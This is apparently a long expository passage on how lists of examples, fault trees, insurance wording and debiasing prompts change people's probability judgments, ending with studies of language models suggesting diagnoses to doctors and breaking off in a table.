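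This explanation assumes that people use the same samples for both sides, so that the two probabilities add up to 100%. Dasgupta (2019), in *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines*, restricts that assumption to cases where the listener can easily see that one side or the other must be true. The benchmark is 91% for the gastrointestinal side and therefore 9% for the respiratory side. Anyone who already gives the respiratory side more than 9% will be further from the benchmark after hearing the list. A speaker can therefore make a respiratory disease seem more likely by naming unlikely alternatives, without saying anything false. Windschitl and Chambers also found that the effect was smaller when people had longer to think.

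A related effect involves real evidence. Suppose the doctor hears that the patient's grandmother had stomach cancer. Dasgupta and colleagues represent this by raising the prior for stomach cancer from 5% to 6%, which raises the benchmark for a gastrointestinal disease by about a tenth of a percentage point. But in the simulation the judged probability falls, because the remark also sets the starting point at stomach cancer, and that outweighs the increase in its probability. Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman, who described this "weak evidence effect" in 2011, think people concentrate on the weak cause they have just heard about and neglect stronger ones.

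The benchmark here has to include the fact about the grandmother, since the doctor now knows it. A doctor whose judgment was at or below the benchmark still ends up further from it, even though the fact is true, relevant and correctly points towards a gastrointestinal disease.

### Four experiments

To test these predictions on people, Dasgupta and colleagues used their questions about imagined scenes instead of diseases. Participants recruited online were told that a friend had named one object in a scene, such as a table. They then used a slider from 0 to 100 to judge how likely the scene was to also contain an object starting with a certain letter. The packed question asked about any object starting with C. One unpacked version listed a chair, a computer and a curtain first, and the other listed a cannon, a cow and a canoe first.

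In the first experiment, each person answered nine questions, three in each wording, with 20 seconds per question. The second used the same examples in different surroundings. A bed skirt and a bedspread are likely near a pillow but not near a tap, while a bucket and bread are likely near a tap but not near a pillow. The third experiment repeated the first with five seconds per question and extra money for speed. In the fourth, people had to remember three digits while they answered.

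The table gives the size of each effect divided by its standard error, so values above about 2 are unlikely to be due to chance. The ranges in the last column come from Dasgupta's thesis.

| Experiment | People | Rise with likely examples | Fall with unlikely examples | Best-fitting number of samples (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic version | 59 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 230 (191 to 269) |
| 2. Changed surroundings | 180 | 0.7 and 0.1 | 3.3 and 4.3 | Fitted together with experiment 1 |
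| 3. Five-second limit | 62 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 170 (94 to 246) |
| 4. Digits to remember | 69 | 4.2 | 7.3 | 110 (74 to 146) |

The fall appeared every time. In the second experiment it switched from one list to the other when the surroundings changed, so it can't be caused by something peculiar about words like "bread". The rise did not appear in that experiment.

Time pressure and memory load should have strengthened both effects, because they leave people with fewer samples. In the third experiment, which had a five-second limit, the rise was larger in the faster half of the answers than in the slower half, but the fall was about the same. Dasgupta adds that the overall effects in that experiment were about as large as in the first. Under memory load, the fall was larger than in the first experiment, but the rise did not reliably change. In an abstract deposited at MIT in October 2016, Dasgupta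 and colleagues mention only two experiments. In the January 2017 version, they report all four and describe the prediction about time pressure and load as partially confirmed.

Even the partial confirmation is uncertain. The third and fourth experiments used different participants from the first and paid them differently, so comparing them with the first is not the same as randomly assigning people to a short or long time limit. Answer speed within the third experiment was not randomly assigned either, because people chose how fast to answer. The intervals for 230 and 170 samples also overlap, so only the memory load clearly reduced the fitted number of samples.

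The evidence that unlikely examples lower people's judgments is stronger than the evidence that likely examples raise them. In an earlier study, Sloman and colleagues (2004) found that unlikely examples lowered judgments, but likely examples raised them only when the category was vague. Even that rise came from a single item, which asked about guns that people buy at a hardware store and mentioned staple guns, which many people would not have counted. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that their own deadline made the rise visible, because in their model it disappears after fewer samples than the fall does. That may be right, but the second experiment had the same 20-second deadline and showed no rise.

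### Explanations without a chain

The noisy-counting model of Costello and Watts can produce a rise in a different way. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) applies it to cases where people judge each part of a category separately and the experimenter adds up their answers. If people misread one memory in ten, an event with a true probability of 60% gets an average judgment of 58%. If the event is split into three parts of 20% each, every part gets an average judgment of 26%, for a total of 78%. Each extra part adds more error, so the total grows with the number of parts. The average judgments of an event and its opposite still add up to 100%, because their errors cancel.

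In the survey reported in *Medicine in words and numbers*, people's probabilities in the three diagnosis vignettes added up to more than 100%, and the excess was greater when the list of diagnoses was longer. This fits the general pattern for separate estimates, but it doesn't explain why a single question about a whole category gets a lower answer when it mentions a canoe. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that the noisy-counting model never makes the unpacked judgment lower than the packed one.

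Quantum models can accommodate it, since they allow the answer to depend on how a question divides up an event. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) lists both effects among the findings that a theory of judgment should cover, including the lower judgment when a question splits an event into something unlikely and a remainder. Sloman and colleagues offered the simpler explanation that unlikely examples distract people from likely ones. On any of these accounts, a speaker can lower a judgment by mentioning a true but improbable example.

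More recent experiments suggest that some of the fall may come from arithmetic mistakes. Karmarkar and Kupor told people that they had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Participants who also read a list of seven kinds of flea, each responsible for 7% to 10%, rated the infection as less likely. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, repeated the experiment and asked people to explain their answers.

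Most people who saw the list still answered close to 58%. The average fell because a minority gave very low answers. Some of them had averaged the seven numbers, which gives about 8%, instead of adding them up. In the sample of 192 people, the list had no detectable effect on those whose explanation mentioned the 58%, but a very large effect, 1.17 standard deviations, on those whose explanation didn't. Among people who seemed to understand the task, a smaller effect of 0.40 standard deviations remained. Ingendahl and colleagues acknowledge that people may have made up their explanations after giving a low answer.

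The flea experiment is unusually easy to judge by the posterior criterion because the question includes the benchmark, 58%. Listing the fleas fails the criterion because it moves the average answer away from that figure. But most readers are hardly affected, and a reminder to add the percentages could probably help the few who are. The scene experiments give no percentages, so mistakenly averaging them can't explain the results for the cannon and the canoe.

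### True reminders under the criterion

People's answers in these experiments rise or fall depending on which examples they hear, even though the wordings contain nothing false. Stomach cancer is a gastrointestinal disease, and "canoe" starts with C. Under the posterior criterion, then, a speaker can't defend a list just by pointing out that everything on it is true.

We can't tell from the experiments alone which wording to prefer. If two wordings get different average answers, at least one average must differ from the benchmark, but it could be either. Dasgupta and colleagues compare people's answers with each other and with a model that takes a limited number of samples. To find the benchmark, we would need to know how many other objects the scene contains, which the question leaves out. Their model fit best with six hidden objects in the first experiment, three under the time limit and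 two under memory load. If each hidden object has a 10% chance of starting with C, the probability of at least one is 47% with six objects and 19% with two, so an average answer of 35% would be too low if there were six and too high if there were two.

The wordings may also give people slightly different evidence. Someone who hears about a cannon and a cow may reasonably wonder whether the friend is hinting at something. The experimenters chose their lists without any particular scene in mind, so the lists carried no information, but the participants couldn't be sure of that.

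A reminder may also affect answers to later questions. In the follow-up study, improbable examples in one question lowered people's answers to the next. A further experiment with a memory load led Dasgupta and colleagues to think that people carry over a summary of their first judgment rather than the individual samples. Checking only the first answer could therefore miss part of the harm.

Whether a remark passes also depends on how long the listener thinks. The colleague's remark about tuberculosis passed on the average formulation because the doctor's chain ran for five visits. If she stops after four, her average confidence in a cold is 46%, which is 25 points too low. Without the remark it would have been 24 points too high, so the remark fails. Her expected squared error is not lower with the remark than without it until she has made eight visits. If the colleague wants to help, he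 should give her time to think before he asks for her answer.

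## Fault trees and insurance offers that list possible causes

An engineer may start diagnosing a machine's repeated breakdowns by listing the possible causes, and a salesman may show a customer the same list to sell breakdown insurance. Their motives don't affect the posterior criterion, so the result depends on how lists of causes change judgments and on where the benchmark comes from.

### Branches missing from a fault tree

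A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches and divides each branch into more specific causes. Engineers use fault trees to estimate how likely complex systems are to fail, so a forgotten branch can make a system look safer than it is.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice when branches are missing. Their tree of reasons a car might not start had branches for the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". They asked some people to imagine 100 cases of a car that won't start and divide them among these seven branches. Others did the same with a tree that was missing three of them.

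A car with a faulty ignition still won't start when the tree leaves out ignition. To be consistent, people who saw the shorter tree should have added all the cases from the missing branches to "all other problems". They added far too few, which made the remaining branches look more common. Both college students and experienced mechanics made this mistake. *Fault Trees* also reports that adding detail within the branches had only small effects, but splitting a branch in two made it seem more important.

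*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about a subject were more accurate with shortened trees than people who knew less, but still didn't adjust fully for what was missing.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may not think of the missing causes. They may be unsure what belongs under "all other problems" and assign a missing cause to one of the branches shown. Or they may trust the person who drew the tree to have included everything important. Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and separately observed which causes people could think of.

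For the posterior criterion, the third explanation differs from the other two. Someone who trusts a competent engineer has some reason to think the missing branches are rare, so her benchmark for "all other problems" is lower than it would be with the full tree. If she has simply forgotten about ignition, the benchmark is the same for both trees, and the whole shortfall is a mistake.

### Support theory

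Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler gave a general account of such effects in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, so a packed question and its unpacked version can get different answers.

Each description A has a support s(A), a number that represents how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than an alternative B is

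P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If A covers two possibilities that can't both be true, A₁ and A₂, the theory assumes that

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

The first inequality means that listing the possibilities never reduces the support. Listing members of A therefore tends to raise A's judged probability, and listing members of B tends to lower it. The second inequality means that total support may be higher still when people judge the two possibilities separately.

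The theory predicts that people's answers will add up to more than 100% when there are three or more possibilities and people judge each one against all the others lumped together. When A and B are the only two possibilities, P(A, B) and P(B, A) have the same denominator and add up to exactly 100%.

The first inequality doesn't always hold, since unlikely examples such as a canoe can lower a judgment. *Support Theory* also reports that the excess is smaller when people judge frequencies instead of probabilities. But people judging frequencies can still neglect omitted causes, as they did in the car experiment, which asked them to divide up 100 cases.

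### An actress with abdominal pain

In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) tested support theory on doctors. They gave 59 junior hospital doctors at Stanford a description of a 22-year-old actress with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half's list also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. All the doctors knew that the patient had exactly one condition and that their answers should add up to 100%.

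| | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Gastroenteritis | 31% | 16% |
| Ectopic pregnancy (by subtraction) | 19% | 15% |
| Everything else | 50% | 69% |

Support theory reproduces this pattern fairly well if we extend its formula to lists of more than two possibilities. If the supports under the short list are 31 for gastroenteritis, 19 for ectopic pregnancy and 50 for "everything else", the last must rise to about 111 for "everything else" to reach 69%. The total support is then 161, so the theory predicts 19% (31/161) for gastroenteritis and 12% (19/161) for ectopic pregnancy. The actual averages were 16% and 15%.

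Brenner and Koehler extend the theory by dividing the support for a category into contributions from its members. A possibility contributes less when it is included in a category without being named. In these terms, the diseases that the short list lumped together had about 45% (50/111) of the support they had under the long list.

"Everything else" covers the same diseases in both lists, so at least one of its two averages must be 9.5 points or more from the benchmark. The long list brought the average closer to the benchmark if the benchmark is above 59.5%, and took it further away if the benchmark is below that.

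Redelmeier and colleagues describe the general error as discounting unspecified possibilities, which suggests that the short list gave the worse answer. This is plausible, because pain in the lower right of the abdomen is a classic sign of appendicitis, so a doctor who forgets appendicitis has missed an important possibility. But they also accept that the long list may only have drawn attention to diseases the doctors had already considered, in which case it gave them no reason to change their minds.

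### The pull towards equal shares

The doctors' averages for the long list are suspiciously close to what someone who knew nothing about medicine would say. Dividing 100% equally among the six categories gives 17% to each of the two diseases and 67% to the other four categories together. The doctors' averages were 16%, 15% and 69%.

Psychologists use the term partition dependence for the way that judgments change with how a question divides up the possibilities. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models it as a mixture of the person's own support for an event and a prior belief that all the categories are equally likely. Suppose the person's own assessment is correct and equals the benchmark q. If the list has n categories, and k of them make up the event in question, the judged probability is

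P = (1 − λ)q + λk/n

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on equal shares. Subtracting q from both sides gives the error:

P − q = λ(k/n − q)

A list causes no error if an event's share of the entries equals its benchmark probability. Otherwise, the list pulls the judgment towards that share.

For example, suppose that λ is 0.4 and that 30% of cars that won't start have a battery problem. On a tree with seven branches, people put the battery's share at 24%. If the engineer splits the battery branch into "flat battery" and "corroded terminals", the battery has two branches out of eight and their judgment rises to 28%, which is closer to the benchmark of 30%. But if only 10% of the cars have a battery problem, the same split raises the judgment from 12% to 16%, which is further from the benchmark of 10%.

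An engineer who wanted an accurate answer could give a cause responsible for 30% of breakdowns three of the ten entries on a list. But he would have to know the frequencies already, and then he could just tell people what they are. If he doesn't know them, he still has to divide up the causes somehow, and his choice will influence the answer even if he has no preference about what it should be.

A salesman who does have a preference can take advantage of this. Suppose a washing machine has a 10% chance of breaking down within two years. If he asks the customer to choose between "it breaks down" and "it doesn't", the model with λ = 0.4 gives an average answer of 26%. If he lists nine kinds of breakdown and one entry for "no breakdown", the average rises to 42%.

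These figures assume that λ is the same for everybody, which is unlikely. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of a 2003 study by Fox and Rottenstreich, found support for partition dependence, but the effect varied more with context than expected. The formula also can't fully explain the actress's case, because the averages for gastroenteritis would require λ = 0.9, while those for ectopic pregnancy would require λ = 0.24.

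Similarly, Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found that the way people divided money among beneficiaries depended on how the options were grouped. In their other studies, grouping had a weaker effect on people who had more experience telling the options apart or stronger preferences.

### Heart attack outcomes with recorded frequencies

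Redelmeier and colleagues had a better benchmark in their second study. They gave 52 expert doctors in Tel Aviv a description of a 67-year-old farmer who had just had a heart attack. Each doctor judged the probability of one outcome, knowing that other doctors were judging different ones.

| Outcome | Average judgment |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
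| Lives for between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Since the farmer will have exactly one of these outcomes, the probabilities should add up to 100%. The four averages added up to 164%, so they were too high by 16 points on average. All four were also higher than the frequencies in the medical literature, so here we can check the answers against outside data as well as against each other.

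The pull towards equal shares can't explain why 55% and 69% were too high. Each doctor had to choose between one outcome and everything else, so equal shares would be 50% each. A pull towards 50% might raise a low probability, but it can't push one above 50%.

Recorded frequencies only approximate the benchmark posterior, which has to account for everything the doctors knew about this farmer. He had no fluid on his lungs and his blood pressure wasn't low. If the published figures include sicker patients, his chance of dying in hospital was lower than those figures, and 14% would be an even greater overestimate. His chance of living another ten years would be higher, so 69% might be less of an overestimate than it appears.

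Redelmeier and colleagues also checked whether people overestimate any outcome they are asked about. They gave the farmer's case to 149 medical students in Toronto. Half judged the probability that he would survive his hospital stay, and the other half the probability that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%, as support theory predicts for two possibilities. This also counts against the idea that people take a question about an outcome as a hint that it is likely, since that would have raised both averages.

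The students' answers were consistent with each other, but they were probably less accurate than the experts'. The experts gave 14% for dying in hospital, which was above the recorded frequency, and the students gave 21%. Checking answers for consistency can reveal that there is a mistake somewhere, but it is a poor substitute for comparing them with recorded frequencies, because consistent answers may all be mistaken.

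Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to break up broad categories and compare equally specific possibilities. They suggest that listing the alternatives to a diagnosis may reduce overconfidence in it. The farmer's case supports this advice better than the actress's does, because the doctors overestimated whichever outcome they heard about when its alternatives were unspecified. But no doctor in that study saw all four outcomes together, so we don't know how much a full list would have helped.

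### A list that leads to more scans

Lists can also change decisions. In the last of their studies, Redelmeier and colleagues described a journalist with a fever and a headache who had been taking steroids for lupus, an autoimmune disease. They asked 148 medical students whether to order a CT scan of her head. Half the students read that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". The others read a list that also included a brain infection, bleeding around the brain and two kinds of inflammation. Of the students who read the short version, 20% recommended a scan, compared with 32% of those who read the long one.

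Whether the additional scans were a good idea depends on how likely the serious diseases were and how much harm it does to miss them. Suppose that missing one is 50 times as bad as ordering a needless scan. A scan is then worthwhile whenever the probability of a serious disease that it would detect is above about 2%. If the benchmark probability was 5%, the long list prevented some bad decisions, and if it was 1%, the list caused some.

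A clinic that makes money from scans could give doctors the same list as a careful colleague. If the doctors responded as the students did, they would order 12 more scans per 100 patients in either case. Under the posterior criterion, the two interventions would be equally good or bad, unless the doctors knew something about the source of the list that made the choice of diseases informative.

### Insurance offers

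In 1993, Johnson, Hershey, Meszaros and Kunreuther reported that people were willing to pay more for hospital insurance that covered "any disease or accident" than for insurance that covered a hospital stay "for any reason". People also offered more for flight insurance that covered terrorism alone than for flight insurance that covered death from any cause. The purchases were hypothetical, but Johnson and colleagues also pointed to similar effects in real insurance markets.

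The broader policy pays out whenever the narrower one does, so it should be worth at least as much. Some of these offers must therefore be mistaken, but the mistake could be in either direction. Suppose the broad hospital policy is worth £100 to a customer who knows the right probabilities, and the narrow one £90. These values include something for peace of mind, so an insurer can charge less and still make a profit. Two groups of customers might make the following average offers:

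| Policy | Worth | Customers who forget risks | Customers who exaggerate risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Any reason" | £100 | £60 | £110 |
| "Any disease or accident" | £90 | £80 | £130 |

Both groups offer £20 more for the narrow policy. For the forgetful customers, naming diseases and accidents reduces the error from £40 to £10. If the insurer charges £75, they buy the narrow policy and are £15 better off, although they would have refused the broad one at that price. For the customers who exaggerate, the error grows from £10 to £40. They would buy the narrow policy even at £125, which is £35 more than it is worth to them. Johnson and colleagues' comparison shows that people are inconsistent, but we can't tell from it which group they resemble.

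An offer of money also isn't a probability judgment, and people may offer more for terrorism insurance because terrorism frightens them, without thinking it more likely. The offers are still inconsistent, because the broader policy would also pay out after a terrorist attack. But the mistake may not be about probability, in which case the posterior criterion doesn't apply directly and we have to judge the offer by the customer's expected loss.

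A list of causes has a different effect in an insurance offer than in a fault tree. The fault tree starts from a car that hasn't started, so its branches divide a fixed total of 100 cases. If the engineer adds a branch for ignition, fewer cases are left for the others. In an insurance offer, every listed cause is another way the customer could come to need the policy, and the alternative is that nothing happens. A year without a hospital stay is hard to divide into equally specific possibilities, so an insurance customer would find it difficult to follow the advice that Redelmeier and colleagues give to doctors.

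The engineer also has more reason than the insurer to correct a misleading list. If repair records show that a tree makes people overestimate battery problems, an engineer who wants accurate estimates will redraw it. An insurer who learns from claims records that his customers overestimate their risks has a financial reason to leave his list as it is. The list may still help customers who had forgotten some of their risks, but he profits from it whether or not it helps them.

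## Asking people to think of alternatives themselves

Whoever lists the possible causes influences the answer by choosing which ones to include. A speaker can avoid making that choice by asking the listener to think of the possibilities. For example, the doctor's colleague could ask "What else might it be?" instead of mentioning tuberculosis.

On the chain account, the doctor then starts from the cold she already has in mind and proposes other diseases. If she makes five visits, as before, her average confidence in a cold is just under 80%, about eight percentage points above the benchmark posterior. The question also reduces her expected squared error slightly, from 0.057 to 0.053. So it passes on both the average and the squared-error formulations, while naming tuberculosis passed only on the average one.

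These figures apply only if she thinks of tuberculosis once she starts looking for alternatives. If she doesn't, she keeps weighing colds against flu and stays at around 95%.

### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, proposed that several biases all arise because people fail to consider possibilities at odds with their current beliefs. In one experiment, they studied how people assess new evidence on social issues, where people tend to be less critical of evidence for their own side. In the other, they studied how people test their impressions of someone's personality.

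In both experiments, Lord and colleagues either told people to consider the opposite or gave them materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. For comparison, they told other people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Considering the opposite reduced the bias more, even though the instruction to be fair made it more obvious what the experimenters wanted. This is probably because someone who tries hard to be fair can still weigh only the hypotheses she has thought of.

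The strategy also works on experts. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) found that a suggested value had less influence on experts' estimates if they first listed arguments against it.

It is harder to say whether considering the opposite brought people closer to the benchmark posterior. Someone with good reasons for her opinion should be somewhat suspicious of a study that contradicts it, because a faulty method could explain the surprising result. She may therefore be wrong to treat both sides' studies equally.

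Agreement between people is no better as a measure. Suppose two people give a claim probabilities of 90% and 40%, and the benchmark for both is 85%. If considering the opposite moves them to 55% and 50%, they almost agree, but their average distance from the benchmark has grown from 25 points to 32.5. Polarization may also be less common than people think. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) reports that people with moderate views infrequently become more extreme after seeing mixed evidence, although a well-known 1979 study suggested that such evidence makes attitudes more polarized.

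### Explaining a second outcome

After people explain how something could happen, they tend to think it is more likely, even if they know the outcome is hypothetical. In *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) tested whether explaining a second outcome removes this effect, and whether the second outcome has to be the opposite of the first.

In their first study, 307 students read about a successful and an unsuccessful fire fighter and saw four answers each had given on a test of risk-taking. Some students then explained why risk-taking might go with success, why it might go with failure, or why it might make no difference. Others explained two of these. Everyone then estimated the correlation between risk-taking and success on a scale from −1 to 1.

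Students who explained nothing estimated 0.32 on average. Those who explained only a positive relationship estimated 0.65, and those who explained only a negative one estimated −0.17. But students who explained two relationships averaged between 0.26 and 0.33, whichever two they explained. When giving reasons for their estimates, these students were just as likely to mention a relationship they hadn't explained as one they had. Explaining a second relationship seems to have led them to consider others as well.

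Hirt and Markman call these judgments debiased because they match those of students who explained nothing. But each fire fighter had given two risky answers and two cautious ones, so the data showed no relationship. If the benchmark is therefore zero, the students who explained only a negative relationship were closer to it than those who explained nothing, and a second explanation moved them further away. However, eight answers from two people are very little evidence. A reasoner who already had good grounds to think that fire fighters need to take risks would hardly change her mind, and her benchmark might well be about 0.3. The second explanation improved the judgments of students who had explained a negative relationship only if the benchmark was above about 0.07.

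The second study used a football match between two invented teams, Norwood and Medway. Students who explained both a narrow and a convincing win for the same team also gave judgments like those of students who explained nothing. Yet their memories remained one-sided. When they had explained two Medway wins, 69% of the relevant facts they recalled favoured Medway, compared with 62% for students who explained nothing. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people judge simply by counting the facts they can recall. Hirt and Markman think people imagine how the match might go and judge an outcome by how easily they can imagine it.

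The third study elicited the judgments most like those the posterior criterion evaluates. In 1993, 115 baseball fans estimated the probability that the Montreal Expos would win their seven-team division.

| What the fans explained first | Average probability of an Expos win |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| An Expos win | 69% |
| An Expos win, then a Cardinals win | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Cubs win | 51% |
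| An Expos win, then a win by a team they chose | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Marlins win | 64% |

The Marlins were a new team that nobody expected to do well, and explaining how they might win hardly lowered the probability that fans gave the Expos. A speaker who wanted to keep that probability high could therefore appear balanced by asking fans to explain a Marlins win. He can't do this if the fans choose the alternative themselves, and their own choices worked as well as any that Hirt and Markman supplied.

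Even 46% was probably too high for the Expos. Fans who gave no explanations ranked the Phillies slightly above the Expos on average. If the Phillies were at least as likely to win, the two teams would have a combined chance of at least 92%. That would leave at most 8% for the other five teams, four of which the fans considered fairly plausible winners. Bringing people back to what they would have said anyway can therefore leave a large error.

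### When ten alternatives are worse than two

*When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) found that asking people for ten alternatives helped less than asking for only a few. Its two experiments were on hindsight bias, which is people's tendency to think that an outcome was more predictable than it was.

Students read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some learned that the British had won, and others that the Gurkhas had. In the second experiment, some then listed either two or ten ways the other side could have won. Everyone who knew an outcome estimated how likely they would have thought it was if they hadn't been told.

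| Condition | Average probability of the reported outcome | Contribution to squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Not told who won | 48% | 0.0003 |
| Told, no alternatives | 58% | 0.007 |
| Told, two alternatives | 54% | 0.002 |
| Told, ten alternatives | 68% | 0.032 |

Students who tried to list ten alternatives had the strongest hindsight bias, although they managed almost nine on average. Listing two seemed to reduce the bias a little, but the difference from listing none was small enough to be due to chance. In the first experiment, students put the losing side's chance of winning at 45% after listing two ways it could have won, and at 24% after trying to list ten.

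The last column of the table does not depend on what the benchmark is. Let q be the benchmark probability of a British victory, based on the story without its ending. The benchmark for a Gurkha victory is then 1 − q. Sanna and colleagues found no difference between students who read about a British win and those who read about a Gurkha win, so suppose that both groups gave the side they had read about the same average probability p. The squared distance from the benchmark, averaged over the two groups, is

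½[(p − q)² + (p − (1 − q))²] = (p − ½)² + (q − ½)²

The task affects only the first term, which is the one in the table. Asking for ten alternatives therefore fails the criterion for the two groups taken together, whatever the benchmark is, though it can still help one of them. If the British had a 70% chance of winning, students who listed ten alternatives were two points off after reading about a British victory and 38 points off after reading about a Gurkha victory.

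Sanna and colleagues think this happens because alternatives are hard to think of, and people take the difficulty as a sign that there are few. The median difficulty rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 3 for thinking of two alternatives and 6 for thinking of ten. The sampling models contain no term for effort, so they can't explain why a longer search would make people less accurate.

Sanna and Schwarz repeated the result with real events. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias* (2003), people listed four or twelve ways a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have turned out differently. Listing twelve again increased the bias, unless people blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias* (2002), furrowing their brows while considering alternatives had a similar effect to listing many of them. A frown made at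 an experimenter's request provides no evidence, unlike a failure to recall something, which can be weak evidence that it is rare. The benchmark therefore stays the same, and the change in judgment is a mistake. Both papers come from the same group of researchers as the original experiments, so they are not fully independent evidence.

Other prompts to consider more possibilities can also backfire. Hu and Simmons (2023) had people predict sports results or other participants' preferences and say how likely each possible outcome was. In ten studies, they found that estimating the probability of every outcome usually increased overconfidence, apparently because it reinforced what people already believed. Earlier research had suggested that it reduces overconfidence.

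Reducing overconfidence wouldn't be enough to meet the posterior criterion either. Suppose the benchmark probability of infection is 90% for five patients and 10% for another five. A doctor who gives all ten patients 50% isn't overconfident, because about half of them will have the infection. But each of her judgments is 40 percentage points from the benchmark.

### The cost of thinking for longer

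Thinking of alternatives takes time, which the posterior criterion doesn't count. Suppose a traveller has to choose between two roads, and taking the faster one is worth £10 to her. She imagines the morning's traffic a few times, notes which road is faster each time, and takes the one that was faster more often. Imagining each morning takes time worth 10p to her. The benchmark probability that the first road is faster is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%.

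| Mornings imagined | Expected squared error | Chance of taking the faster road | Value minus cost of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 66.7% | £6.57 |
| 3 | 0.056 | 70.0% | £6.70 |
| 5 | 0.033 | 71.4% | £6.64 |
| 9 | 0.019 | 72.7% | £6.37 |

Even if she could think forever, she would take the faster road only 75% of the time, because the traffic is uncertain. The first few samples bring most of the benefit. Vul and colleagues make this argument in general terms and conclude that when samples take time, it is often best to take very few.

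If a friend persuades her to imagine nine mornings instead of three, her expected squared error falls by two thirds, so his intervention passes the posterior criterion, but she is 33p worse off. For a single trip, imagining nine mornings is also worse than imagining one. But if she uses the same judgment on two days, with the same road and the same chances, the better choice is worth more than the extra time.

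### Scoring a nudge by the decision

A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that is meant to influence people without restricting their options. Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths (2020), in *Optimal nudging*, propose a way to calculate which nudge is best. They model a person who starts with some beliefs and can carry out mental steps, each of which costs something and makes her beliefs more precise. At some point she stops and chooses the action that looks best. A nudge makes some of the steps cheaper, so she is more likely to take them. The nudger has a limited budget for these reductions and spends it so as to maximize

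E[U(a) − C]

where a is the action the person chooses, U(a) is its true expected value and C is the total cost of her thinking. The nudger could also leave out C and maximize the quality of the decision alone, or maximize the probability that she chooses a particular action.

To test this, Callaway and colleagues had 150 people choose between six gambles in each problem. The colour of a ball drawn at random determined what the chosen gamble paid. Some payoffs were hidden, and revealing one took up to four clicks, at one point per click. The clicks stood in for mental steps. In half of the problems, an algorithm chose which payoffs would take fewer points to reveal, with a budget of six points for the reductions. In the other half, three payoffs picked at random each took two fewer points to reveal.

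| Average per problem | Random reductions | Chosen reductions |
|---|---|---|
| Payout | 85.54 points | 93.14 points |
| Cost of clicks | 3.99 points | 3.48 points |
| Payout minus cost | 81.55 points | 89.66 points |

People earned about eight points more with the chosen reductions, and all but half a point of that came from better choices. The demonstration's weakness is that the algorithm knew every hidden payoff, and a helper who knew that much could tell people which gamble to choose. Someone who asks a doctor "What else might it be?" usually doesn't know the answer and can't see the doctor's mental steps. Callaway and colleagues accept that outside the laboratory, a nudger would have to infer those steps from behaviour.

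Their score and the posterior criterion can disagree in both directions. The friend who makes the traveller imagine nine mornings passes the criterion but lowers the score. A nudge can also raise the score but fail the criterion. Suppose a gamble pays 129, 60 or 54 points with equal probability, an average of 81, and the other gambles are worth 75. If someone assumes 75 for any payoff she hasn't considered, a nudge that makes her consider only the 129 raises her estimate for the first gamble from 75 to 93. Her estimate goes from six points too low to 12 points too high, but she now chooses the best gamble.

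The two also give different results for a nudge that makes thinking easier without changing anyone's judgment. The nudge raises the score but doesn't satisfy the posterior criterion, because people's judgments are no closer to the benchmark.

We can't use the score to tell help from manipulation unless we also specify whose aims it represents. If the objective were to get people to take a particular action, the same method would find the nudge that leads to the most marquee hires. Callaway and colleagues see an advantage in having to state the objective, because people can then see what a nudge is for. They leave out what people might infer from a nudge about the nudger's goal. The benchmark posterior includes that inference through its model of the speaker.

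The simplest way to fix the posterior criterion is to include the listener's thinking time in the expected loss. A speaker who asks for ten alternatives would then have to show that thinking of them is worth the time.

### AI systems that suggest diagnoses

Large language models can give a doctor a list of alternative diagnoses in seconds. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested one they had trained to suggest rare diseases. They randomly assigned 84 doctors from 28 hospitals to diagnose five cases using the internet, either with or without the model, and 76 finished. The model raised the doctors' diagnostic accuracy by 21 percentage points.

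But a list does not always help. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and others got help from GPT-4 (released in 2023) in one of three formats.

| Format | Gain in radiologists' accuracy (95% interval) | GPT-4's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 75% |
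| Five diagnoses, most likely first | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 65% (80% for the whole list) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 80% |

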